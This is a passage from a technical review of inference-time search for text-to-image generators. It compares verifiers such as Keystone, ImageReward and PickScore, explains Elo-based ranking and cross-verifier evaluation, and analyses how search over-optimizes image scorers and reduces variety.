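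Comparing every pair of images would break the ties, but 64 candidates form 2,016 pairs. Rawal and colleagues therefore use ratings to shorten the list and comparisons to order what is left. They keep track of the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The procedure has three stages:

1. The judge rates every candidate, and each one gets a starting Elo rating of 1500 + 100 × (score − 5). A score of 9 becomes 1900. The top half stays.
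2. The program sorts the remaining candidates and has the judge compare neighbours in the list, with an average of 1.5 comparisons per candidate. Results that the judge reports with high confidence move the ratings further. The top half stays again.
3. The judge compares every remaining pair, and the candidate with the highest Elo rating wins.

Judging 64 candidates this way takes 232 calls: 64 ratings, 48 comparisons among the 32 that remain, and 120 among the last 16. Rawal and colleagues estimate roughly one and a half calls per candidate, but that is close only for small pools, because the number of comparisons in the last stage grows with the square of the number of candidates.

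The first cut still depends on the ratings. If 40 of the 64 candidates share the top rating, eight of them drop out by chance. This does much less harm than choosing the winner by chance, since the other 32 go on to the comparisons.

Rawal and colleagues compared several ranking methods on 100 prompts from GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of detailed prompts, giving each method the same time limit. Methods that combined ratings with comparisons did best. Comparing every pair did worse than ratings alone when time was short, because it left less time to generate candidates. A knockout tournament did poorly at every time limit, since one wrong judgment can eliminate the best image. Judges with 7 and 9 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, which was worse at telling images apart, and one with 72 billion, which was too slow.

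Better ranking also makes the search follow the judge more closely, including its errors. With coarse ratings, the search picks at random among the candidates tied for the top rating, which limits how far it can exploit the judge. When comparisons are used to rank those candidates, any of the judge's preferences that the user does not share will have more influence on the result.

### Typed questions and the weakest answer

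Sabour and colleagues wrote their clock questions by hand for one prompt. Fan and colleagues automated this step for prompts about objects. Their method, Keystone, turns the prompt into a set of questions, each with a fixed type of answer:

- For presence and number, the judge gives the probability that a statement is true. A prompt for four bananas leads to two questions: whether there are exactly four, and whether there are five or more.
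- For colour, the judge says whether the object has the requested colour. If the prompt gives two objects different colours, the judge instead chooses each object's colour from a list.
- For position, the judge says whether one object is, for example, left of the other, and also draws a box around each. The program then calculates from the boxes whether the relation holds.

The score of an image is its weakest answer:

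score = the smallest of P(yes) for everything that should be true and 1 − P(yes) for everything that should be false.

If the judge gives 0.80 for exactly four bananas and 0.35 for five or more, the score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.35, which is 0.65. For position, the program averages the lowest answer score with a score calculated from the boxes.

With this rule, one strong answer can't make up for a weak one. The two clocks in the earlier example would score 0.10 and 0.65, so the search would choose the second. But a single mistaken answer can give a good image a low score, and longer prompts give the judge more questions to get wrong. If the judge wrongly gives a low answer 5% of the time, independently for each question, a correct image avoids such a mistake 90% of the time with two questions but only 66% with eight.

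GenEval supplies a list of objects, numbers, colours and positions for each of its prompts. For other prompts, Fan and colleagues have a language model write the list before any image exists. They tested the model on GenEval's 553 prompts, and it reproduced the benchmark's full list for 546. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different spelling of "hair drier", but in one case the model reversed the relation between two objects. A search based on that list would favour images that show the opposite of what the user asked for.

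### How well judges read previews

A search could abandon bad candidates early if its judge scored previews accurately. ImageReward doesn't for counting prompts, where its accuracy on previews was close to chance. Fan and colleagues ran the same test on other judges, using pairs of step-8 previews. GenEval's evaluator determined which candidate in each pair ended up correct. The table shows how often each judge scored the correct candidate's preview higher.

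| Prompts about | Keystone | VQAScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Position | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Colour of one object | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Keystone did better on position with these blurry previews than VQAScore did with finished images (0.87 against 0.79). Fan and colleagues explain that reward models respond to texture and fine detail, which early previews lack, while the answers to questions about number and position depend only on the layout.

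Colour is much harder. Keystone reached only 0.62 on previews of single coloured objects, and 0.68 on the finished images. Dropping candidates at step 8 because of their colours is therefore not much better than dropping them at random.

Fan and colleagues measured these figures on the prompts they used to choose their settings. On GenEval's official prompts, which they had kept separate, Keystone's accuracy was 0.84 for counting and 0.79 for position. HPSv2.1 scored 0.73 and 0.53, and ImageReward scored 0.61 and 0.54. Keystone's lead is somewhat smaller on these prompts but still large.

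Most of the judge's advantage over HPSv2.1 and ImageReward comes from the model that answers the questions. Fan and colleagues used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer. When asked only whether the image showed everything in the prompt, Jev ordered 67% of step-8 pairs correctly, averaged over GenEval's categories. With the full set of questions, it ordered 70% correctly, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1 and 56% for ImageReward.

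Larger or generally more capable models were not always better judges. On a subset of the images, using only yes-or-no questions, Jev ordered 71% of pairs correctly, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B 67% each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66%, and Qwen3-VL-235B 64%. GPT-5.4, Claude and the larger Qwen model gave their probabilities as whole-number percentages, and 5–20% of their pairs tied. This answer format may explain some of their disadvantage.

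### Best-of-N with different verifiers

Fan and colleagues also used the Keystone score as an ordinary best-of-N verifier on finished images. Every verifier chose from the same candidates, so their results differ only because of which images they picked. With one candidate, overall accuracy on GenEval is 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how accuracy rises with the number of candidates.

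| Verifier | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 | N = 7 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| VQAScore | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| HPSv3 | 0.725 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| ImageReward | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.767 |
| PickScore | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
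| HPSv2.1 | 0.719 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| CLIP score | 0.708 | 0.720 | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.740 |

Keystone gave better results with four candidates than any other verifier did with eight. Choosing among the eight candidates with GenEval's own evaluator gives 0.90, the highest score any verifier could reach with these images. Keystone achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain, and VQAScore a little under half.

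The largest differences were on position. A single image placed objects correctly 26% of the time. Best-of-8 raised this to 58% with Keystone, 41% with VQAScore, 34% with ImageReward and 29% with HPSv2.1. Searching with HPSv2.1 would therefore help very little with a prompt such as "a cup to the left of a plate".

Keystone has an advantage on these prompts because it applies GenEval's own position rule to the judge's boxes. However, the rule accounts for little of the gain. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered only the yes-or-no questions and drew no boxes, best-of-8 still reached 55% on position and 0.819 overall.

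The benefit was much smaller on GenAI-Bench, which uses VQAScore as its grader and has many prompts that involve more than objects, numbers and positions. Fan and colleagues tested two searches on it that use Keystone to read previews. Averaged over four generators, the searches beat best-of-N with the strongest alternative verifier by only 0.010 and 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the questions leave unchecked

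A judge that checks only for the requested content does not reward images for being well made. Rawal and colleagues told their judge to ignore minor visual flaws when rating images, and to consider only how well the images matched the prompt when comparing them. Keystone's questions cover objects, their properties and the relations between them, but not the style of the whole picture, so a photograph of two cats could get a perfect score for the prompt "a watercolour of two cats".

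A judge can also overlook extra objects. Keystone checks for too many objects only when the prompt is about counting. For other prompts it checks only that at least one of each requested object is present, so a cluttered table can pass as easily as a tidy one. Ban and colleagues warn that, in training, rewards for including the requested content may similarly lead a generator to clutter the picture with objects that make a concept easier to recognize. Best-of-N can likewise favour the cluttered images that the generator already makes.

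Fan and colleagues checked whether Keystone's choices lost quality by scoring them with two reward models. The best-of-8 images scored higher on average than a random candidate on both HPSv2.1 (29.02 against 28.49) and ImageReward (1.10 against 0.92), so the search did not generally pick images that these models score lower. But both scores also depend on how well an image matches its prompt, which could explain the increase. Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs showed that neither model detects defects reliably.

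The obvious remedy is to add questions about style and defects. The defect questions should come at the end, when the judge sees the finished image, because fine defects are not visible in a blurry preview. They also work better as a veto, because under the weakest-answer rule a defect question affects the choice only when its answer is the lowest.

People can dislike an image that passes every check on its content. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports its image generator's GenEval results for reference only, because it found a substantial gap between GenEval scores and human preferences.

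### When the benchmark's detector is wrong

GenEval's evaluator can also misjudge an image's content. It uses an object detector to find objects and CLIP to help check their properties. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a different evaluator, reports that the detector often misses clearly visible objects in both real photographs and generated images.

The problem may be growing as generators improve. *EPIC* (2026), a study of another search method, notes that GenEval's fixed evaluator can fail to recognize objects in the output of current generators. The study used GPT-5.5 to re-examine images that the evaluator had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged all three rejected single-object images correct and disagreed with the evaluator about some counts, colours and positions. GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, but a prompt such as "a photo of a backpack" leaves little room for interpretation.

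These errors affect the comparison of verifiers, because GenEval's evaluator determined which candidates counted as correct in both of Fan and colleagues' GenEval tests. If the evaluator misses a backpack, a judge that correctly detects it loses credit. Random errors like this lower every verifier's results and make the differences between verifiers look smaller. Errors that a verifier shares with the evaluator raise that verifier's score. For example, GenEval determines whether one object is left of another by comparing the centres of their bounding boxes, with a margin that depends on the objects' sizes. Where that rule disagrees with what a person would call "left of", Keystone's box score tends to follow the rule and gets credit for it.

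## Testing the result with measures the search did not use

Only a measure that played no part in the search can show whether the images improved. An evaluator that shares errors with the verifier overstates the improvement, and all the errors are shared when the target verifier, the one the search maximizes, also grades the result. Its score would rise even if it measured nothing. If a verifier gave each image a random number from a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 64 images would still score, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

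### Grading a search with its own verifier

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". Several verifiers each selected an image, and ImageReward then scored all the selections. The image that ImageReward had selected contained a banana but got by far the highest score. Anyone who looked only at ImageReward scores would conclude that this search had worked best.

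The averages show a similar gap. With Wan2.1 1.3B, a small generator, the average ImageReward score was 0.33 without search. It rose to about 1.22 when ImageReward guided the search, but only to about 0.65 when HPSv3 did and 0.59 when VQAScore did. Part of the extra gain may be real, because ImageReward may measure qualities that the other two don't, but we can't tell how much from the ImageReward score alone.

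Rawal and colleagues also report these self-graded gains as 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. These percentages are hard to compare because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would not change which image wins, but it would cut the 270% gain to 67%.

The timing of the rise in ImageReward score is more informative, because nearly all of it came with the first batch of candidates and the score then stayed flat for the rest of the 300-second search. If scores were normally distributed, the best score would keep rising, from about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean with 8 candidates to 2.3 with 64. The flat score suggests that many candidates get close to the highest score ImageReward gives, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. Rawal and colleagues suspect the same and call it over-optimization.

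General vision-language models did better as verifiers in this test. They improved scores on every metric by 6–14%, although they never produced the highest score on a metric that had also served as a verifier.

### A procedure for cross-verifier evaluation

A held-out verifier is a scoring model that evaluates the result but never takes part in the search. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, conclude that a gain on an optimized score needs confirmation from outside that score. They also found that images can gain on preference measures without matching the text better, and that optimizing a reward can make the images for one prompt more alike. A test therefore needs several measures:

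1. Choose the prompts, the target verifier and the held-out verifiers before the search starts.
2. Generate a pool of candidates for each prompt and score all of them with every verifier.
3. Calculate the average of each score at every budget, starting with a single unsearched image.
4. Measure how varied the returned images are.
5. Show people searched and unsearched images for the same prompts, without telling them which is which.

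The first step prevents a biased choice of evidence. With five independent held-out measures and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a user picks the number of candidates using a held-out score, that score becomes part of the search. The final test then needs another verifier or new prompts, such as the official GenEval prompts that Fan and colleagues kept separate.

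The third step needs no extra images for best-of-N, because a large pool contains many smaller ones. Rank the M candidates for a prompt by target score, with 1 as the best. If a search had drawn only n of them at random, the candidate with rank r would have won with probability

C(M − r, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each candidate's held-out score by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected held-out score at budget n.

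For example, the four invented candidates from the first section had target scores of 6.9, 6.2, 6.1 and 2.8, and true qualities of 5, 7, 6 and 4, respectively. The table assumes a held-out verifier that measures true quality exactly.

| Candidates compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected target score | 5.50 | 6.53 | 6.73 | 6.90 |
| Expected held-out score | 5.50 | 5.83 | 5.50 | 5.00 |

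The target score rises throughout, while the held-out score peaks at two candidates and ends below the baseline without search. Testing only one and three candidates would have shown no change in the held-out score, which is why the test needs to cover every budget. Real curves are much noisier and need to be averaged over many prompts.

For variety, Rawal and colleagues use the Vendi Score. A network measures how similar each pair of images is, and the results form a matrix. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that matrix, scaled to add up to 1, then

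Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 for n identical images and n for n completely different ones. Four copies each of two unrelated images score 2. Rawal and colleagues applied it to the candidates explored during a search. To find out whether the returned images have become more alike, a user would instead run several independent searches for the same prompt and compare the winners' score with that of an equal number of images generated without search. This multiplies the computation, so it suits a small subset of prompts.

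Rawal and colleagues also recommend looking at a representative sample of images to check whether the verifier's judgments match the images' quality. This matters most when the verifier is much older than the generator.

### Four searches on DrawBench

Ma and colleagues carried out part of this procedure with FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench. They ran best-of-N with each of four verifiers and scored the returned images with all the metrics. Each search used 2,880 NFE per prompt, enough for 96 images at 30 steps each. An asterisk marks a score that the search used.

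| Verifier | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION aesthetic | 6.38* | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82* | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58* | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06* | 0.77* | 1.41* | 88.18 |

The scores with asterisks all rose, as they would in almost any search, so the evidence comes from the other scores. With ImageReward as the verifier, all three held-out measures rose, although the aesthetic score barely changed. The CLIPScore search improved ImageReward by 0.25 but lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11, and the aesthetic search lowered CLIPScore by 0.02. The ensemble contains three of the four metrics, so only the Gemini grade can test it, which is why Ma and colleagues added the grader.

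They describe the two losses as an effect of verifier hacking. Both losses were small compared with how much each score rose when the search used it. The aesthetic score rose by 0.59 in its own search and fell by 0.11, about a fifth as much, in the CLIPScore search. The ratio for CLIPScore is similar (a rise of 0.11 and a fall of 0.02), though rounding to two decimals makes it imprecise.

A mild trade-off seems a better description. The lower CLIPScore suggests that pictures chosen for visual appeal, which the aesthetic score stands for, matched their prompts slightly less well. It does not show that the search failed to make them more appealing. The Gemini grade rose in both searches, which is also evidence against a general decline in quality. The trade-off can still be a failure for some users. On T2I-CompBench, which scored only the match with the prompt, the aesthetic search gave lower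 texture accuracy than no search.

### What the Gemini grade measures

The grader, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was instructed to score each image from 0 to 10 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, with a short justification for each score, and then to give an overall score. Ma and colleagues report the results on a scale of 0 to 100. The aesthetic search's gain of 1.75 is therefore less than a fifth of a point on the original scale, equivalent to slightly less than one extra point per image on one of the five criteria.

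The overall grade can rise while accuracy falls. The instructions for grading originality include "creativity beyond a literal interpretation", so a stylized image that departs from the prompt can lose a point for accuracy and regain it for originality. For example, without any search, the smaller model PixArt-Σ got a slightly higher overall grade than FLUX.1-dev (84.67 against 84.29). Its accuracy grade was almost 5 points lower, but its originality grade was 5.7 points higher.

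Ma and colleagues report separate grades on the five criteria only for the ensemble search. About 70% of that search's total gain after 64 iterations came from originality and emotional resonance, the two criteria people are probably least likely to agree on, though accuracy also improved. For the aesthetic search, they report only an overall grade of 86.04, so accuracy could have risen or fallen.

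The sample size also limits what can be concluded from the smaller differences. Each search returned one image for each of 200 prompts, and the table gives averages without error bars. If the change in grade varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change would have a standard error of 0.7 and a 95% margin of error of about 1.4. The ensemble's gain of 3.89 would then be clearly above zero, and the aesthetic search's gain of 1.75 only just distinguishable from it. The difference of 0.11 between the aesthetic and CLIPScore searches could easily be due to chance. Researchers who keep the grade for each prompt can calculate the actual standard deviation, which may be larger or smaller than 10.

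### When held-out verifiers agree

Using several held-out verifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) counted how often four scoring models agree. They trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise, before the image is generated. For each of 100 prompts, a network chose the noise with the highest predicted score out of 100, and the generator SDXL made an image from it. Kim and Mills then counted the prompts on which each scoring model rated this image above an ordinary one.

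The table shows the counts for the network that did best. The last column is the product of the individual shares, which is how often the models would agree if their verdicts were independent.

| Models that preferred the chosen image | Prompts out of 100 | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 58 | – |
| HPSv3 | 61 | – |
| PickScore | 56 | – |
| ImageReward | 43 | – |
| HPSv2 and HPSv3 | 43 | 35 |
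| HPSv2 and PickScore | 41 | 32 |
| HPSv3 and PickScore | 42 | 34 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 30 | 25 |
| HPSv3 and ImageReward | 29 | 26 |
| PickScore and ImageReward | 27 | 24 |
| HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore | 34 | 20 |
| All four | 16 | 9 |

HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore each scored the chosen image higher than the ordinary one on most prompts, but ImageReward usually scored the ordinary one higher. The first three also agreed with one another more than with ImageReward. On 34 of the 43 prompts where HPSv2 and HPSv3 both scored the chosen image higher, PickScore did too, compared with 22 for ImageReward. A study that used only the first three would report that every model's scores supported the method, but all four scored the chosen image higher on only 16 prompts.

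These counts come from too few prompts to settle whether the method works. With 100 prompts, a count of 58 has a margin of error of about 10 either way, so it is consistent with no effect. The network had also learned to predict HPSv2 scores, so HPSv2 is not a held-out measure.

Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better targets than ImageReward, because gains on them carry over to other metrics more often. But gains also carry over when the metrics share biases, and these models have a lot in common:

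- *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025), a study of another search method, evaluated its images with HPSv2, PickScore, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and all of these except ImageReward depend on CLIP.
- HPSv3's training data extends the HPSv2 dataset and keeps its prompts. *HPSv3* also used the aesthetic score to choose some of its real photographs, taking the top 10% in each category.
- HPSv2 and ImageReward started from different networks but share a source of prompts. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection that users of an image generator wrote.

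ImageReward can be wrong when it disagrees with the other scorers. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", it gave the lowest score to an image that showed four dogs, while HPSv2 and HPSv3 scored that image highly. PickScore gave its highest score to an image with three dogs. Held-out verifiers should have different origins from one another, like the members of an ensemble, and should also differ from the target. If PickScore is the target, ImageReward and a vision-language model that answers questions about the prompt would be a better pair than HPSv2 and HPSv3.

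### What people prefer

Few studies have had people compare the images that a search selects. The most direct is *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), in which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues introduced PickScore. They made 100 images for each of 100 prompts with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, combining 5 starting noises with 20 prompt templates. One template left the prompt unchanged, and others added phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed". For each prompt, the researchers selected one image using PickScore, one using the aesthetic score and one using a version of CLIP. Their friends and colleagues then compared the PickScore selection with the alternatives.

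| PickScore's selection compared with | People preferred PickScore's selection |
|---|---|
| Random image from the unchanged prompt | 71.4% |
| Random image from a random template | 82.0% |
| CLIP's selection | 71.3% |
| Aesthetic score's selection | 85.1% |

People preferred PickScore's selections to unsearched images by well over the margin of error, which is about 9 percentage points for 100 comparisons. But the candidates differed in wording as well as noise, so some of PickScore's success may have come from avoiding bad templates.

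The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how often people would prefer the aesthetic score's selection to an unsearched image, which the study did not test directly. People preferred PickScore's selection to an unsearched image from the original prompt with odds of 2.5 to 1, and to the aesthetic selection with odds of 5.7 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 0.44 to 1 for the aesthetic selection against the unsearched image, so people would choose the aesthetic selection about 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 50% for CLIP's selection.

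Searching with the aesthetic score may therefore have produced worse images than no search, even though it raised the Gemini grade on DrawBench. This estimate assumes that preferences follow the model across all the comparisons, and the templates again complicate it. The aesthetic selection has a win rate of about 44% against a random image from the same mixed pool, which is close to chance.

Kirstain and colleagues also tested the selected images with other scoring models. The image selected with PickScore had a higher CLIP score than the one selected with the aesthetic model on 90.5% of prompts, and a higher aesthetic score than the one selected with CLIP on 68.5%. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because PickScore is a fine-tuned version of the same CLIP model.

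In *MIRA*, a study of gradient search, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared their method, MIRA, with an earlier one, DNO, on images that both had optimized for the aesthetic score. DNO's images scored higher, but 100 participants preferred MIRA's in 80.3% of comparisons. GPT-4o, which judged the same two methods on a set of animal prompts, chose MIRA's in 80.0%. A vision-language model's judgments can therefore come close to human preferences, at least when the difference is this large.

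### Designing a human comparison

Studies that changed the generator by other means offer useful test designs. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) asked annotators to compare images separately on the accuracy of the text in the image and on visual quality. *FOCUS* (2025) asked which image showed all the subjects correctly and used visual preference only to break ties. Separate questions are better for detecting verifier hacking because they can reveal a gain in one quality and a loss in the other.

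*GDRO* (2026) examined a generator trained with reinforcement learning to produce legible text. The generator had learned to make the text so dominant that it crowded out other details. Twenty-one people compared its images with those of other models, judging 20 sets of four images on text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. Their answers showed a decline in the match with the prompt and in general quality, which a question about the text alone could have missed.

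The number of prompts should depend on how small a difference matters. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level needs roughly:

- 30 comparisons if people choose the searched image 75% of the time
- 190 comparisons if they choose it 60% of the time
- 780 comparisons if they choose it 55% of the time.

These figures assume a different prompt for each comparison. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* used 30 prompts with one annotator each, so it could reliably detect only large preferences. *FOCUS* collected 2,000 judgments from 50 participants, but they covered only 150 prompts, with one image per method for each prompt. Having more people judge the same pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts.

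Human judges also make errors. Kirstain and colleagues asked annotators to predict which image the person who wrote a prompt had preferred. The annotators, who did not know what that person had in mind, scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guesses. If a search serves one user, that user's blind choices are better evidence than a panel's.

### Reading the scores together

Some combinations of scores are evidence for or against verifier hacking, but no single score is enough to identify it. Each pattern below compares images generated with and without search for the same prompts.

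| Pattern | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The target score, unrelated held-out scores and human preference all rise | The images have improved | Keep the search and check variety |
| The target score and related held-out scores rise, but unrelated ones do not | The scoring models may share a bias | Ask people, or add a different kind of verifier |
| The target score rises, but every held-out score stays flat | The search may be selecting errors, or a quality that the other models miss | Look at the images |
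| The target score keeps rising, while held-out scores rise and then fall | Over-optimization | Use the budget at which the held-out scores peak, and confirm it on new prompts |
| One held-out score falls slightly, while a broad grade rises | A trade-off between qualities | Test separately the quality that the task needs |
| The target score jumps with the first few candidates and then stays flat | The verifier no longer separates the best candidates | Use a finer verifier before adding candidates |
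| Individual images score well everywhere, but variety falls | The search returns a narrow range of images | Search less, or select images as a set |
| People prefer the images with the lower target score | Verifier hacking or over-optimization | Change the verifier or limit the search |

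## Choosing how to search among seeds and how far to go

A user who has a verifier and a way to check it still has to decide which noises to try and when to stop. Best-of-N draws each noise at random, regardless of earlier scores. Other searches use the scores so far to choose what to try next. Ma and colleagues found that best-of-N quickly converges on whatever the verifier overrates, so they built two of these other searches, which change a candidate only slightly each time, hoping to reduce the problem.

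### Three search algorithms

Random search is the best-of-N procedure described in the first section. Ma and colleagues ran it with pools of up to 256 noises. On ImageNet, they saved time by denoising each candidate with 50 network evaluations and regenerating only the winner with 250. With fewer than 50 evaluations per candidate, quality rose faster at first but ended lower, and using more than 50 brought little further gain.

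Zero-order search starts from one noise and improves it:

1. Draw a random noise, called the pivot.
2. Make N neighbours, each at the same small distance from the pivot.
3. Denoise every neighbour to a finished image and score the images.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and return to step 2.

"Zero-order" means the method needs only scores, not gradients. With two neighbours per round and 30 steps per image, a budget of 2,880 NFE allows 48 rounds.

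The step size determines how local this search is. Suppose each neighbour is √(1 − ε²) times the pivot plus ε times fresh noise, which keeps the noise at its usual overall size. If the steps go in unrelated directions, the noise after 48 rounds has a correlation of 0.79 with the starting noise when ε = 0.1, but only 0.10 when ε = 0.3, so the larger step size in effect moves the search to a new seed.

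Similar noises don't always give similar images. Zhai and colleagues prove that the distance between two noises does not control how far apart the resulting image distributions are, and they show that tiny changes to a noise can produce a markedly different image.

Search over paths changes the image partway through denoising:

1. Draw N noises and denoise them to a chosen noise level.
2. Make M copies of each partly denoised image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
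3. Denoise the copies to slightly below the level where step 2 began.
4. Score a preview of each copy and keep the best N.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then return the image with the highest score.

Ma and colleagues stopped step 1 at a noise level of 0.11, raised it to 0.89 in step 2 and lowered it to 0.08 in step 3. Each round lowers the noise by only 0.03 overall, so about four rounds finish the image. If these levels use the 0-to-1 scale of the flow models described earlier, 0.89 is close to pure noise, and each round redraws most of the picture. The previews at 0.08 would then be nearly finished images, which verifiers can judge much better than early previews.

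### How the search lost variety on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues saw the loss of variety they called verifier hacking in an experiment with SiT-XL, which generates images of a requested ImageNet class, such as "Siberian husky". The verifier was a classifier built on either CLIP or DINO, a network that learned to represent images without labels. For each image, they tried many starting noises and kept the one whose result the classifier matched most strongly to the requested class. They then compared the selected images with real ones using four measures.

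The Inception Score depends on an older classifier, InceptionV3, which gives each image a probability for every class:

Inception Score = exp(average KL divergence between one image's class probabilities and the average over all images).

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the whole set covers many classes. Here the requests already guarantee many classes, so a generator that always made the same husky and the same volcano could still get an excellent score.

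Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. A network turns each image into a list of features, and images with similar features count as close. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to real ones. Recall is the share of real images that are close to generated ones. With pictures of huskies, for example, recall falls if the generator stops making some kinds of husky.

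The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) combines both concerns in one number, and lower is better. It summarizes the features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. An invented example shows how FID can improve and then get worse:

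| Images | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| No search | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Moderate search | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Heavy search | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

Heavy search brings the average generated image closest to the average real one, but it also makes the images too similar to one another, which outweighs the improvement.

Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern. As the search grew, Inception Score and precision kept rising while recall fell, and FID suddenly increased past a certain number of candidates.

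### Why a verifier that scores single images misses this

Each search returns the highest-scoring image for one request, and that score doesn't depend on what the other searches returned. Suppose one seed in ten produces an image that shows the husky's face from the front, and the classifier always scores those images highest. Front-facing huskies then make up 10% of the results without search, 34% with 4 candidates, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. Each image may be a good picture of a husky, and the average score rises with the number of candidates. That average would be highest if every result were a copy of the single best image.

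This loss matters to someone making training data or illustrations for a series, or to someone who wants several options to choose from, but not to someone who needs only one picture of a husky.

A verifier could instead score each candidate by what it adds to the set. Ma and colleagues did this using FID itself as the verifier. They started with 1,024 unselected images and calculated their mean and covariance. From each group of candidate batches, they added the one that brought the whole set closest to the real images, then updated the mean and covariance, repeating this until they had 50,000 images. They call verifiers of this kind a more fundamental solution, but the method needs a large set of real images for comparison, which a user with an unusual prompt does not have.

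### Does local search reduce hacking?

On ImageNet, with the DINO classifier as the verifier, both local methods (zero-order search and search over paths) somewhat reduced the loss of variety while the Inception Score continued to rise. Each zero-order search stays near its own random starting noise, so different searches are less likely to end at the same kind of image. The benefit depended on small steps. With a larger step size, zero-order search reached the highest Inception Score of the three settings tested, but its FID began to rise after about 1,000 NFE.

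The evidence from text prompts is much weaker. Ma and colleagues ran all three algorithms with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, using 2,880 NFE each. These are the results when the LAION aesthetic score was the target:

| Search | Aesthetic (target) | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Zero-order | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.90 |
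| Paths | 6.31 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 85.86 |

Local search did not clearly give better held-out scores than random search for a similar target score, as it should have if it avoided the verifier's errors. Search over paths scored 0.01 higher than random search on CLIPScore, but lower on ImageReward and the Gemini grade. Zero-order search achieved 92% of random search's gain in both the target score and the Gemini grade. A slightly smaller random search would probably have given much the same result.

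Local search did no better with the other verifiers. The next table gives the increase in the Gemini grade over no search:

| Target | Random | Zero-order | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| CLIPScore | 1.86 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 2.80 | 1.93 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble | 3.89 | 2.96 | 2.55 |

Random search had the largest increase in every row. With 200 prompts, most of these differences are too small to be reliable individually, but none of them favours local search. One other result slightly favours local search. With CLIPScore as the target, random search lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11, compared with 0.07 for zero-order search and 0.08 for search over paths, although the CLIPScore gains were nearly equal.

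These results don't contradict the ImageNet results, because the DrawBench test used one image per prompt and so could not detect a loss of variety. Testing whether local search preserves variety for text prompts would require running several searches on each prompt and comparing the images they select.

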